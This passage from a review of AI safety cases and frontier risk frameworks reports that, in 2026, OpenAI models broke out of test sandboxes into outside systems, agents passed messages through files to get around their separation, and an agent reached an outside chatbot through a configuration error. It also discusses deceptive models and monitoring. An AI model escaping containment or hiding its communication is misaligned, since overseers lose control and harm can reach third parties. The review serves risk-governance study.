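This calculation treats the attempts as independent, but a system could learn from each failure that nobody noticed. Clymer and colleagues therefore suggested letting it practise before measuring how often it succeeds.

The researchers rated 16 specific arguments on how soon a developer could use them, how strong they could be, and whether they would still work for very capable systems. No argument got the highest rating on all three. Like the grades in the July 2023 review, these ratings reflect the researchers' own judgement.

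To combine the arguments into a full safety case, a developer first describes the system and where it will operate, then lists the outcomes it must prevent. Next, it justifies its assumptions about the setting, such as that nobody outside the company can steal the model. It then divides the system into smaller parts and assesses the risk from each part alone, and finally from the parts acting together. Clymer and colleagues modelled this procedure on methods such as FMEA, which Koessler and Schuett had rejected. Assessing the parts together addresses a known weakness of FMEA. For example, a thousand copies of a model might together be able to overwhelm a company's monitoring even if no single copy could.

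### Who has to prove safety, and how much risk is acceptable

In May 2024 *Science* published the final version of *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, by Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023). Buhl and colleagues later cited it as a sign of growing academic interest in safety cases for frontier AI. David Krueger, one of its many co-authors, had also worked on the March proposal.

Krueger and Clymer then contributed to *Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024). The paper argued that regulators should set a limit for each type of risk, and that developers should have to show that they are below it, not just that there is no evidence of danger. In its examples, the limit is one in 100,000 for a global security threat from AI-enabled biological weapons, and one in 1,000 for an unexpected economic shock. The paper stressed that these numbers were only illustrations.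 The table of limits gives no time period, so a reader cannot tell whether one in 100,000 applies to a year, a model or the whole future.

Wasil and colleagues wanted technical evidence from a model's behaviour, its internal workings and the way its developers built it. For internal workings, they proposed a test in which developers receive perhaps 100 models, an unknown number of which are deceptive. All the models behave identically on the inputs provided, so the developers must examine the models' internals to find the deceptive ones. As of 2024, no research of this kind had produced findings that could meaningfully strengthen a safety argument.

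The 2024 proposals also called for evidence about the company itself, including its information security, emergency plans and safety culture. In the nuclear industry, international experts assess a plant's safety culture by watching staff work, interviewing them and examining past decisions. An AI company could commission a similar assessment as a first step toward improving its safety culture, one of the questions the July 2023 review had left open.

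Two of the review's open questions were how much risk a company should accept and how it should report its assessments. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, took up the first. They distinguished limits on risk from limits on what a model can do and on the computing power used to train it. Computing power is easy to measure but says little about risk. Risk is what matters, but estimates of it are unreliable. They therefore recommended that a company:

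1. decide how likely a given level of harm may be
2. map the routes by which a model could cause that harm
3. work out which capabilities would push the risk over the limit
4. use those capabilities as the main trigger for extra safety measures.

Fixing the limit in advance keeps a company from adjusting it to fit the result, but it also gives the company a reason to produce a low estimate. Koessler and colleagues suggested that regulators ask for the reasoning behind each estimate, for example in a safety case, which they called an established tool.

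Other industries offer plenty of limits to copy, but the limits differ enormously:

| Setting | Harm | Unacceptable | Acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| British nuclear plants | Death of a member of the public | Above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year | Below 1 in a million per plant-year |
| British transport of dangerous substances | 1,000 deaths | 1 in 10,000 a year | 1 in a million a year |
| Swiss fixed installations and tunnels | 1,000 deaths | 1 in a billion a year | 1 in 100 billion a year |

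For an accident that kills 1,000 people, the British transport limits accept a risk a thousand times as high as one that the Swiss limits rule out. An AI company could choose either and still follow established practice. Koessler and colleagues thought it might be necessary to weigh costs and benefits directly, since AI's benefits may not be comparable to those of any other industry. Maritime regulators have done this by using revenue to estimate benefits, but a scientific discovery made with AI may be worth much more to society than to the company that sold the model.

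The paper also uses the "reasonably practicable" test, which the 2023 review had rejected. Many industries apply this test between two risk limits. If the risk is above the upper limit, a company may not proceed. If the risk is between the limits, the company must keep reducing it until the test is met. If the risk is below the lower limit, the company doesn't have to reduce it further.

### The four components of a safety case

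In October 2024, Buhl and colleagues described how a company could put together a safety case. They divided the case into scope, objectives, arguments and evidence, and sketched each part for an imaginary model with a trillion parameters.

The scope states the conditions under which the safety case holds. In the sketch, anyone with a free account can use the model through the company's servers, and an AI assistant reports suspected misuse to a member of staff. The scope allows for a year of expected improvements from better prompting and supporting software, and for some further training. If the model improves by more than that, the company has to write a new safety case.

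The objectives are the criteria for "safe enough". In the sketch, a risk is unacceptable if the model has at least a one in ten million (10⁻⁷) chance per year of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths.

The arguments are the reasons for concluding from the evidence that the company has met the objectives. The sketch follows Clymer and colleagues in using an inability argument, which is that the model cannot cause serious harm because it does not cross any of several "red lines", or capability limits. The evidence includes a report on how the company identified risks, the results of consulting experts about the red lines, tests of the model, a report by outside red teams and a forecast of how much the model could improve after release.

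Buhl and colleagues did not claim that this sketch would be good enough for a real model, and its threshold shows how demanding a real safety case could be. The threshold is ten times stricter than the British limit for an acceptable transport risk, but it allows 100 times the risk that the Swiss limits already count as unacceptable. It also covers smaller events than the catastrophes the paper is about, which start at around tens of thousands of deaths.

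No company could demonstrate such a low probability from its safety record. A model would have to operate for about 30 million years without causing a disaster before the record alone gave 95% confidence that the yearly risk was below 10⁻⁷. The company therefore has to argue indirectly, and tests of the model provide only part of the argument. If the tests leave a 1% chance that the model has an undiscovered dangerous ability, then to meet the objective the company would have to show that, even with this ability, the model would have less than a one in 100,000 chance per year of causing 1,000 deaths. That chance depends on how many people want to cause such harm, what else they need and how well their targets can defend themselves.

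A single threshold also sets the same limit for very different disasters. At a probability of 10⁻⁷ a year, an event that kills exactly 1,000 people causes an average of 0.0001 deaths a year, while human extinction would cause about 800. Clymer and colleagues had recommended stricter limits for worse outcomes, and a real safety case would need several such limits.

Buhl and colleagues expected the first safety cases to have looser objectives, perhaps only that a model stays below certain capability limits. Such an objective is more practical, but the company would still have to explain why a model below those limits is safe enough.

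### Using the 2023 techniques in a safety case

If a company wants to release a model that might help someone attack a power grid, it could support its safety case with four techniques from the July 2023 review. The sketch by Buhl and colleagues includes one of them by name and a general version of another, but not the other two.

| Claim in the safety case | Technique | In the paper by Buhl and colleagues? |
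|---|---|---|
| The company has looked systematically for ways the model could cause harm | Risk taxonomy | Yes, in the risk identification report |
| The capability limits are strict enough | Delphi technique | In part: the paper lists expert consultation but does not name Delphi |
| Safeguards cover every known route to harm | Bow tie analysis | No, a possible addition |
| Staff would respond to warnings in time | STPA | No, a possible addition |

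The company starts with a taxonomy that sorts possible attacks by target and by the kind of help an attacker would need. One category is attacks through a supplier's software. The team realises it has no test for these and adds one. A reviewer can see the categories and the tests in the risk identification report and ask about any that are missing. The taxonomy cannot prove that the list is complete, so the sketch also calls for outside verification.

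Next, the company has to decide how capable the model is allowed to be. It asks a Delphi panel how well a model would have to perform on simulated attacks before the yearly risk of 1,000 deaths reached 10⁻⁷. The experts will probably disagree widely, so the safety case should report the range and the reasons as well as the median. The sketch calls for the experts to be named, but a Delphi exercise keeps them anonymous. The company can do both by keeping the experts anonymous to each other and naming them to the reviewer.

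If the model performs well below the limit, the company can make an inability argument and has little need for a bow tie diagram. If it performs above the limit, the company has to switch to a control argument, which depends on its safeguards. The team puts "the model helps someone attack the grid" in the middle of the diagram and lists three causes on the left: a user disguises a request, a criminal takes over a trusted customer's account, or someone steals the model. The team then adds the company's controls, which are training the model to refuse, filtering its answers and monitoring accounts.

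The diagram shows that filtering and monitoring do nothing once a thief is running the model on another computer, and the thief may be able to train it not to refuse. The safety case therefore needs a separate claim that nobody can steal the model, with evidence from a security test. It also needs test results for each of the other controls, because a bow tie diagram shows only where a company has placed its controls, not whether they work.

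The team could use STPA to examine the monitoring in more detail. The AI assistant might flag an attack correctly, but the employee who receives the warning might have 400 others to read first. The claim "monitoring prevents attacks" would then be false, even though "an AI assistant monitors activity" would be true. The company could hire more staff, let the assistant suspend accounts automatically or limit who can use the model.

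These techniques don't produce the final argument. Someone still has to explain why the experts' limit is credible, why the tests would have revealed the relevant abilities, and why the remaining risk is below 10⁻⁷. But without the techniques, the company might have argued carefully about the safeguards for its own servers and overlooked the stolen model.

### Did the 2023 works prepare the proposals?

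The best evidence that the 2024 safety case proposals drew on the reviews is the overlap in the people involved. Koessler, Schuett and Markus Anderljung, a co-author of the survey, all worked on both the risk thresholds paper and the October proposal. Ben Garfinkel, another co-author of the survey, commented on a draft of the October proposal. Clymer had advised on the survey.

The papers on risk thresholds and safety cases also take up two of the review's open questions. Buhl and colleagues recommended that different parts of a company write, review and challenge a safety case, and they cited Schuett's later work on internal audit, one of the practices in the survey. Researchers who had spent 2023 studying risk management in other industries probably made some use of it in 2024.

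The citations suggest a smaller influence:

- Clymer and colleagues cite both 2023 works, but only as calls for evidence.
- Wasil and colleagues cite neither.
- Koessler and colleagues cite the review in a footnote as a source on causal maps, one way to show how risks affect each other.
- Buhl and colleagues cite the review once and the survey not at all. The single citation supports the point that many known risk assessment techniques are difficult to apply to frontier AI, because such systems are opaque and have so many uses.

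The October proposal cites the review when discussing a difficulty, not for any of the techniques the review recommended. The sketch does use taxonomies and expert consultation, but both are so common that their use is little evidence of where they came from.

These researchers took the idea of a safety case from sources other than the 2023 reviews. Clymer and colleagues took it from a 2016 study of safety cases in six British industries, and their diagrams from a British standard. They drew their control and trustworthiness arguments from AI safety researchers who had studied how to contain or supervise models that might be deceptive. Buhl and colleagues took their definition from the British Ministry of Defence and much of their account of the components from the safety engineer Tim Kelly. They also used the argument types that Clymer and colleagues had proposed seven months earlier. They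 cited a 2021 paper on safety cases for autonomous systems that Khlaaf co-wrote, but not Khlaaf's 2023 paper, which recommended safety cases to AI researchers.

References to other industries are also weak evidence that the reviews influenced a proposal, because anyone looking for a way to prove that a dangerous technology is safe would probably have examined those industries. Wasil and colleagues drew on nuclear power, aviation and safety rules for cribs without citing either 2023 work.

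The 2023 works probably helped by strengthening the demand for evidence and giving several researchers experience with risk management, but there is little sign that the proposals' methods came from those works. Clymer and colleagues could have written almost the same paper without them, while the risk thresholds paper looks much more like a continuation of the review. This assessment relies on citations, and people do not always cite what first interested them in a subject, so an interview with the authors could change it.

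### A critique from safety engineering

In March 2026, three researchers from York argued in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that the proposals used the term "safety case" without adopting enough of the practice. They wrote that the reason to use safety cases in AI is their use in safety-critical industries, and that this reason no longer holds if AI researchers leave out the methods those industries rely on.

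The main complaint is that AI safety cases start too late. In other industries, engineers begin a safety case when they start designing a system and maintain it until the system goes out of use, whereas the AI proposals concentrate on whether a finished model is safe to release. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* gives the example of aircraft, which are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout development, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash".

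This criticism is fair to Clymer and colleagues, who focused on deployment decisions, though they also wanted auditors to keep monitoring a system afterwards. It is less fair to Buhl and colleagues, who told developers to start the safety case early, use it to choose safeguards during training and update it after release. The critique acknowledges that they discuss this briefly. But the criticism mostly applies to their sketch, whose evidence consists of risk reports, expert opinions, tests and forecasts. None of this evidence shows that the developers changed the model's design to make it safer.

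The comparison with aircraft has limits. Engineers can predict much of how a wing will behave from its design, but as Khlaaf pointed out in 2023, the way developers design a model to learn does not determine what it learns. Developers therefore have to rely more on tests of the finished model, even if they make careful decisions from the start.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* also finds errors in how AI researchers construct arguments. In a later template for cyberattack risks, which Buhl and Schuett co-wrote, evidence directly supports the claim that an AI system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack. The template should also explain why the evidence is sufficient. For example, a model might fail every hacking test, but that supports the claim only if a real attack would require the same skills.

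The York researchers' own example is a diagram covering two hazards, a model that only pretends to share its developers' goals and a model that can help people make weapons of mass destruction. For each, they list controls during development, at release and afterwards. To reduce the weapons risk, a developer could remove dangerous information from the training data and train the model both to refuse harmful requests and to reason about safety rules before answering. A named person or organisation would then decide whether to accept the remaining risk.

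Their example covers more of a model's life than the 2024 sketches, but its evidence comes from published research rather than a real system. How the final decision would work for the worst risks is also unclear. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* says that the severity of an existential catastrophe seems infinite, and that the "reasonably practicable" test eases this problem. But that test compares the cost of a safety measure with the harm it would prevent. If the harm is infinite, no measure is too expensive, and the developer could never stop adding them.

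The critique recommends that developers identify hazards, assess and reduce the risks, and record the results in a hazard log before they rely on a safety argument. This is close to what Koessler and Schuett wanted companies to learn from other industries, although the critique does not cite their review. The review's techniques would supply material for a safety case throughout a model's development, which is a clearer role than the October proposal gave them.

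In 2025 Ryan Greenblatt, writing for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argued that companies should focus on gathering evidence about risk, because safety cases have bad "epistemic effects". *Clear, Compelling Arguments* replies that a proper safety case gathers such evidence throughout development. Even so, a team that has to argue that its model is safe may look harder for favourable evidence, however early it starts.

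Clymer and colleagues had proposed to remedy this by having outside experts write a "risk case" arguing that the system is dangerous. A regulator would then consider both sides, as in a trial. The York researchers object that risk cases were originally meant to replace safety cases, and that the Ministry of Defence considered and rejected them. The ministry's reasons are worth finding out, but its decision does not show that risk cases would fail for AI. A company could test the idea with little extra work by giving a second team the same evidence and asking it to argue against release.

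## What company documents show about adoption

AGI companies began publishing safety frameworks in September 2023, two months after Koessler and Schuett's review. A safety framework is a company's policy for assessing and reducing severe risks from its most capable models. The idea came from ARC Evals, the Alignment Research Center team that had tested GPT-4 and Claude and later became a separate organisation, METR. Anthropic piloted the first framework, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* later counted twelve.

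### Frameworks built on capability thresholds

*ARC Evals responsible scaling practices* (2023) describes ARC Evals' proposal, which it called a responsible scaling policy. In such a policy, the developer states what level of model capability it can handle safely with its current protections, and at what point continuing would be too dangerous. If a model passes the limit, the developer has to improve its protections before continuing.

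This gave dangerous capability evaluations, the second most popular practice in the 2023 survey, a direct role in decisions. But a capability limit only describes what a model can do, whereas an offshore operator must also consider how likely an accident is and how many people it could kill. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* went further and recommended that companies conduct thorough risk assessments, set risk thresholds in advance, commit to specific protections at each threshold, and be prepared to pause if those protections are not in place.

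### Campos's objection

Siméon Campos, who worked on AI standards and had spent several months studying safety in dangerous industries, thought the companies should have started from existing risk management. Campos's October 2023 post, *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong*, compared ARC's principles with ISO 31000. For Campos, risk management means showing that risks are below an acceptable level, and a developer that understands its system too poorly to do that has failed, even if no test has found a danger.

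The main complaint was that the policies did not say how likely a catastrophe could be. Anthropic's policy said that a model at its third safety level was unlikely to be able to persist in the real world and unlikely to overcome simple security measures against stealing its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Campos pointed out that "unlikely" could mean one in ten or one in 1,000. When both things have to happen and they are independent, the combined chance is one in 100 on the first reading and one in a million on the second, so a reader could not tell which risk Anthropic was accepting.

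The capability limits had a similar problem. One of ARC's examples was a model that could help most people with a life sciences degree develop a biological weapon about as well as specialists with PhDs can without AI. Campos asked whether it would be fine if only 10% of those people could reach that level. Answering that requires deciding what risk of harm is acceptable, such as a 0.1% chance of killing more than 1% of humanity.

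Campos also found no systematic process for identifying risks. Engineers at Chernobyl had not thought the accident there was possible, and a company that tests only for dangers it has already imagined could be surprised in the same way. Campos referred readers to Koessler and Schuett's review for methods of finding risks and estimating their likelihood. He wrote that no AI company had implemented the existing risk assessment frameworks.

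The third objection was to an exception Campos called the "white knight clause", which let a company continue past its limits if it feared that less careful rivals would get ahead. Campos argued that the clause cancels the commitment because every company considers itself one of the careful ones. Anthropic had adopted only a weakened version of the clause.

These are good objections, but some of the supporting evidence is thin. Campos asked acquaintances who were forecasters or safety researchers for the yearly chance that a system at Anthropic's third level would cause human extinction, and reported several answers between 1% and 5%. Campos did not report how many people answered or how they reached their figures. ISO 31000 would not have given Anthropic a number either, because it leaves each organisation to set its own criteria. Campos conceded that risk experts from other industries,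 such as medical devices, considered the ISO standards for AI risk extremely weak.

Campos proposed that an independently selected panel of risk managers, AI experts and forecasters assess whether Anthropic's policy kept risk low enough. The panel would estimate the yearly chance that a particular country steals such a model, and the chance that the theft then leads to a biological attack or a large cyberattack. The method would be public so that outsiders could check it.

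### The defenders' reply

Defenders of the policies accepted many of these gaps. One commenter on Campos's post agreed that the current policies were insufficient, but thought it mattered more whether turning them into law would make better regulation easier to pass later. The commenter expected it would, because AI's growing economic impact would keep creating opportunities to change the rules.

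Evan Hubinger of Anthropic argued in *RSPs are pauses done right* that people who wanted to pause AI development had no coherent policy, and that good responsible scaling policies were a necessary first step. Paul Christiano, who had helped refine the idea of such policies, argued in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* that even a preliminary policy like Anthropic's reduced risk by making protective measures more urgent, and by making a pause more likely if the company could not put them in place quickly. Christiano did not consider voluntary policies a substitute for regulation.

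Both sides therefore wanted regulation but disagreed about whether weak voluntary policies would lead to it or delay it. Campos doubted the promise that companies would raise their standards over time, and asked for an example of an industry that had done so within five years. Aviation had taken decades, with many crashes during that time.

### Comparisons by outsiders

By March 2025, Anthropic had weakened one of its commitments by removing a promise in its original policy to manage the company's finances so that it could support a pause in training. Collman, Rogero and Brewer found this in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* (2025). They wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation, but spoke only for themselves. They reviewed published frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI without scoring them, and concentrated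 on those of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which they considered the strongest.

None of the five frameworks stated how much risk the company would accept after taking precautions. Several also treated a model's test results as if they showed everything it could do, although people may later find ways to make it do more. To show this, Collman and colleagues added the missing words to the companies' sentences. For example, they inserted "we assess to" where Google DeepMind wrote about models that pose risks of severe harm, because the company can act only on the risks it detects.

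They also wrote that no framework provided for assigning probabilities to anything. That is slightly too strong, since they credit Google DeepMind elsewhere with promising to assess the likelihood of dangerous capabilities and risks "where appropriate". They were not neutral readers, since they believed that superintelligence would most likely lead to disaster and expected honest estimates to make the companies look reckless. They had no scoring scheme, so it is hard to know whether other reviewers would have been as severe, though anyone can check whether a framework states an acceptable level of risk.

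The review's quotations also show how quickly companies added safety cases to their documents. Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 came four months after the proposal by Buhl and colleagues. It allowed general release of a model with a critical capability only after a governance body had judged the safety case adequate. Anthropic's policy of March 2025 required an "affirmative case" that a model was still far enough from a capability threshold. Both companies may have revised these rules since, so the quotations are evidence only of their plans in early 2025.

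The International Center for Future Generations, a think tank, compared AI with nuclear power, food, pharmaceuticals and aviation. Behrens and Özcan explain in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds* that government agencies in those industries commonly decide how much risk is acceptable. Companies must then show that they meet the standard, and inspectors keep checking. The US nuclear regulator, for instance, requires operators to keep the chance of reactor core damage below one in 10,000 a year. British operators rely less on numbers and more on safety cases. AI companies mostly chose their own thresholds, and no outsider had an ongoing duty to check that they kept to them.

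This comparison fills a gap in the 2023 review, which left open who should decide how much risk is acceptable. But Behrens and Özcan chose industries partly because they had well-developed risk management systems, so AI was almost certain to look immature next to them. The report also describes President Biden's executive order on AI as current law, but Donald Trump revoked it in January 2025.

In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), reviewers graded companies in six domains. Anthropic had the highest overall grade and led every domain except risk assessment, which OpenAI led. Meta had risen from sixth place to fourth since the previous edition, while xAI had fallen from fourth to seventh. The three companies that failed were xAI, China's DeepSeek and France's Mistral, which came last.

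OpenAI led in risk assessment because it ran a broader set of evaluations and had more varied outside testing. Evaluations and outside testing were among the most popular practices in the 2023 survey, but they are not among the ten techniques in Koessler and Schuett's review. A high rank in risk assessment is therefore little evidence that a company has adopted methods such as bow tie analysis or STPA.

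### OpenAI's 2026 framework and the EU code

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, is closer to ISO 31000 than the scaling policies of 2023 were. It has separate steps for identifying risks, analysing them and deciding whether to accept them. One reason is that OpenAI wrote it to comply with a California law on frontier AI and with the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show that they follow the EU's AI Act.

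Under the code, a company has to model how each severe risk could lead to harm, then estimate the probability and severity of that harm. It can express the estimate as a score, a risk matrix or a probability distribution. To decide whether the risk is acceptable, the company defines risk tiers based mainly on what a model can do and adds a safety margin.

OpenAI develops threat models and risk scenarios for four categories: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It says it estimates severity and probability for all except manipulation, where its methods are at an early stage and it relies more on monitoring after release. It counts an incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage as severe harm, a threshold far below the millions of deaths that Koessler and Schuett had in mind.

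Most categories have three tiers. For biological and chemical weapons, a model in the second tier gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat. A model in the third can help an expert develop a dangerous new one, or can make a biological threat without human involvement when connected to the right equipment. OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having reached a threshold because the company could not rule this out. It also regards one-time test results as a lower bound on what a model can do, as Collman and colleagues had urged a year earlier.

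If OpenAI considers the remaining risk acceptable, it documents why, including foreseeable conditions that would invalidate the justification. For example, a company that accepts a risk because a model is available only through its own servers should reconsider if someone steals the model. This documentation covers part of what a safety case does.

Campos's main complaint still applies, because the framework contains no probabilities and sets no limit on how probable a disaster can be. OpenAI makes the final decision through a "holistic judgment" of the evidence. Readers can tell that the third tier is worse than the second, but not whether OpenAI would accept a one in 100 or a one in a million chance of disaster. The EU code does not require OpenAI to publish such a limit.

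The defenders' prediction has partly come true, since the law now requires frameworks similar to the voluntary ones, and OpenAI acknowledges that its approach draws on METR's proposal. Campos's fear that regulators would copy a model without clear limits on risk has also partly come true. The code improves on the 2023 policies by requiring companies to estimate probability and severity, but capability tiers are still the basis for deciding what is acceptable.

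### From a breakout to safety cases

In July 2026, during a test of hacking skills, OpenAI models broke out of their isolated environment and into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They reached the internet through OpenAI's internal service for downloading software packages, according to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表*, an article on the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (2026). AI agents that were supposed to be separated from each other also exchanged messages by writing files to this service.

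In the framework it published in May, OpenAI had said that it ran its models in sandboxes (isolated computing environments) and restricted their outgoing connections by default. The models got around this control through a service that staff needed for ordinary work. STPA is designed to find unsafe interactions of this kind, but no one can know whether an STPA team would have found this one in advance.

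In August OpenAI announced that it had paused part of an upcoming model's training for two weeks. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites both the breakout and early evidence that another model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets that threshold and requires safeguards for any model that reaches it, even during development. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra had reached the threshold.

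On 20 September an agent in training used a configuration error to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitors noticed within 15 minutes, and a person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the work, which in STPA's terms is a command that came too late. The company then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. It now has a central system that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction. Frontier models also stop if the system itself fails.

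During that pause, OpenAI published initial guidelines for safety cases. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and expects rigorous ones to be harder to produce than in aviation or nuclear power, because complex new behaviour emerges as models become more capable.

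The guidelines apply safety cases to training, whereas Clymer and colleagues had concentrated on release. Covering training partly answers the complaint in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that AI safety cases start too late. But the guidelines were a first version, and OpenAI was still working on a framework to turn them into rules.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, divides a model's life into research, use by employees and release to the public. During research, the company relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it cannot yet count on a model to behave as intended. After release, it relies more on the model's own behaviour, on filters and on investigating misuse. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), a model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the model enters each new stage. Such a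 review gives a safety case a practical use if the reviewers can refuse to let the model advance.

### The 2023 practices in OpenAI's documents

The table compares the ten techniques, the main survey practices and safety cases only with OpenAI's documents from 2026. "Partly" means OpenAI describes the main step of a practice but leaves out important details or has not fully adopted it. "Not found" means the *Frontier Governance Framework* does not mention the practice.

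| Practice | Status | What OpenAI describes |
|---|---|---|
| **Techniques from the July review** | | |
| Scenario analysis | Partly | Risk scenarios, but not how staff develop them |
| Typologies and taxonomies | Documented | Four categories of severe risk |
| Risk matrices | Partly | Estimates of severity and probability, but no matrix |
| Delphi technique | Not found | Expert consultation, but no anonymous rounds |
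| Fishbone method | Not found | A search for root causes after incidents, with no method named |
| Causal mapping | Not found | – |
| Bow tie analysis | Not found | – |
| STPA | Not found | – |
| Cross-impact analysis | Not found | – |
| Checklists | Not found | – |
| **Practices from the survey** | | |
| Risk assessment before deployment | Documented | Evaluations, estimates and a decision on the remaining risk |
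| Risk assessment before training | Partly | Assessments that may take place during development |
| Dangerous capability evaluations | Documented | Tests against the capability tiers |
| Red teaming | Documented | Human experts who try to get past safeguards |
| Outside audits of models | Documented | Outside tests of the most capable models |
| Information security standards | Documented | ISO 27001 and related standards |
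| Board risk committee | Documented | A Safety and Security Committee of the board |
| Chief risk officer | Not found | Several executives who can propose changes to the framework |
| Internal audit | Partly | Legal and compliance reviews, but no audit team |
| Enterprise risk management | Partly | An approach informed by NIST's framework and ISO standards |
| Notifying other AGI companies | Not found | – |
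| **Safety cases** | Partly | A documented justification for accepting risk, and safety cases as a goal for training |

OpenAI has documented most of the survey's practices but few of the review's techniques. Many of the survey's practices came from what companies already did in 2023, so finding them in a company's documents three years later is weak evidence of the survey's influence. The board committee is a more notable change, because AGI companies did not seem to have one in 2023. But OpenAI could have created the committee for many reasons, and it does not credit the survey or the review in any of these documents.

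### What public documents cannot show

A practice missing from the table may still exist inside the company. OpenAI's framework is about 20 pages long and explains how the company meets its legal duties, so it might not name the diagrams its staff draw. A company could also leave some practices out for secrecy, for example to keep its bow tie diagrams from attackers.

A practice can also be documented without being thorough. The framework says that OpenAI "may" obtain input from outside experts, but not how often it does so or what happens if they disagree with the company. The sandboxes that failed in July are a clearer example, because a reader of the May document would reasonably have counted them as an adopted control.

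It is even harder to tell whether an assessment changed a decision. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI said it had delayed GPT-6.1 Astra and other models because meeting its safety standards took longer than expected. That is the kind of effect a risk assessment should have, but the statement comes from OpenAI itself, and outsiders do not know the originally planned release dates. The August pause is equally hard to interpret, because OpenAI had just had both a serious security incident and worrying test results, and it might have stopped the training after the incident alone.

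To settle such a question, an outsider would need the plan from before the assessment, the assessment itself and a record of what managers decided afterwards. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a pilot, started in November, in which METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire evaluate the alignment, safeguards and monitoring of OpenAI's models from inside the company. The arrangements include a secure on-site workspace, discussions with employees, a process for settling disputes and rules for publication. If the assessors can also see release plans and earlier drafts, they could report whether a finding delayed a model or changed its safeguards.

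EconoTimes reported that California sued OpenAI in November over at least 80 incidents in which its AI agents had allegedly escaped testing environments. The lawsuit could make internal risk assessments public, but it could also discourage companies from writing candid ones, as participants in the 2023 workshop had feared.
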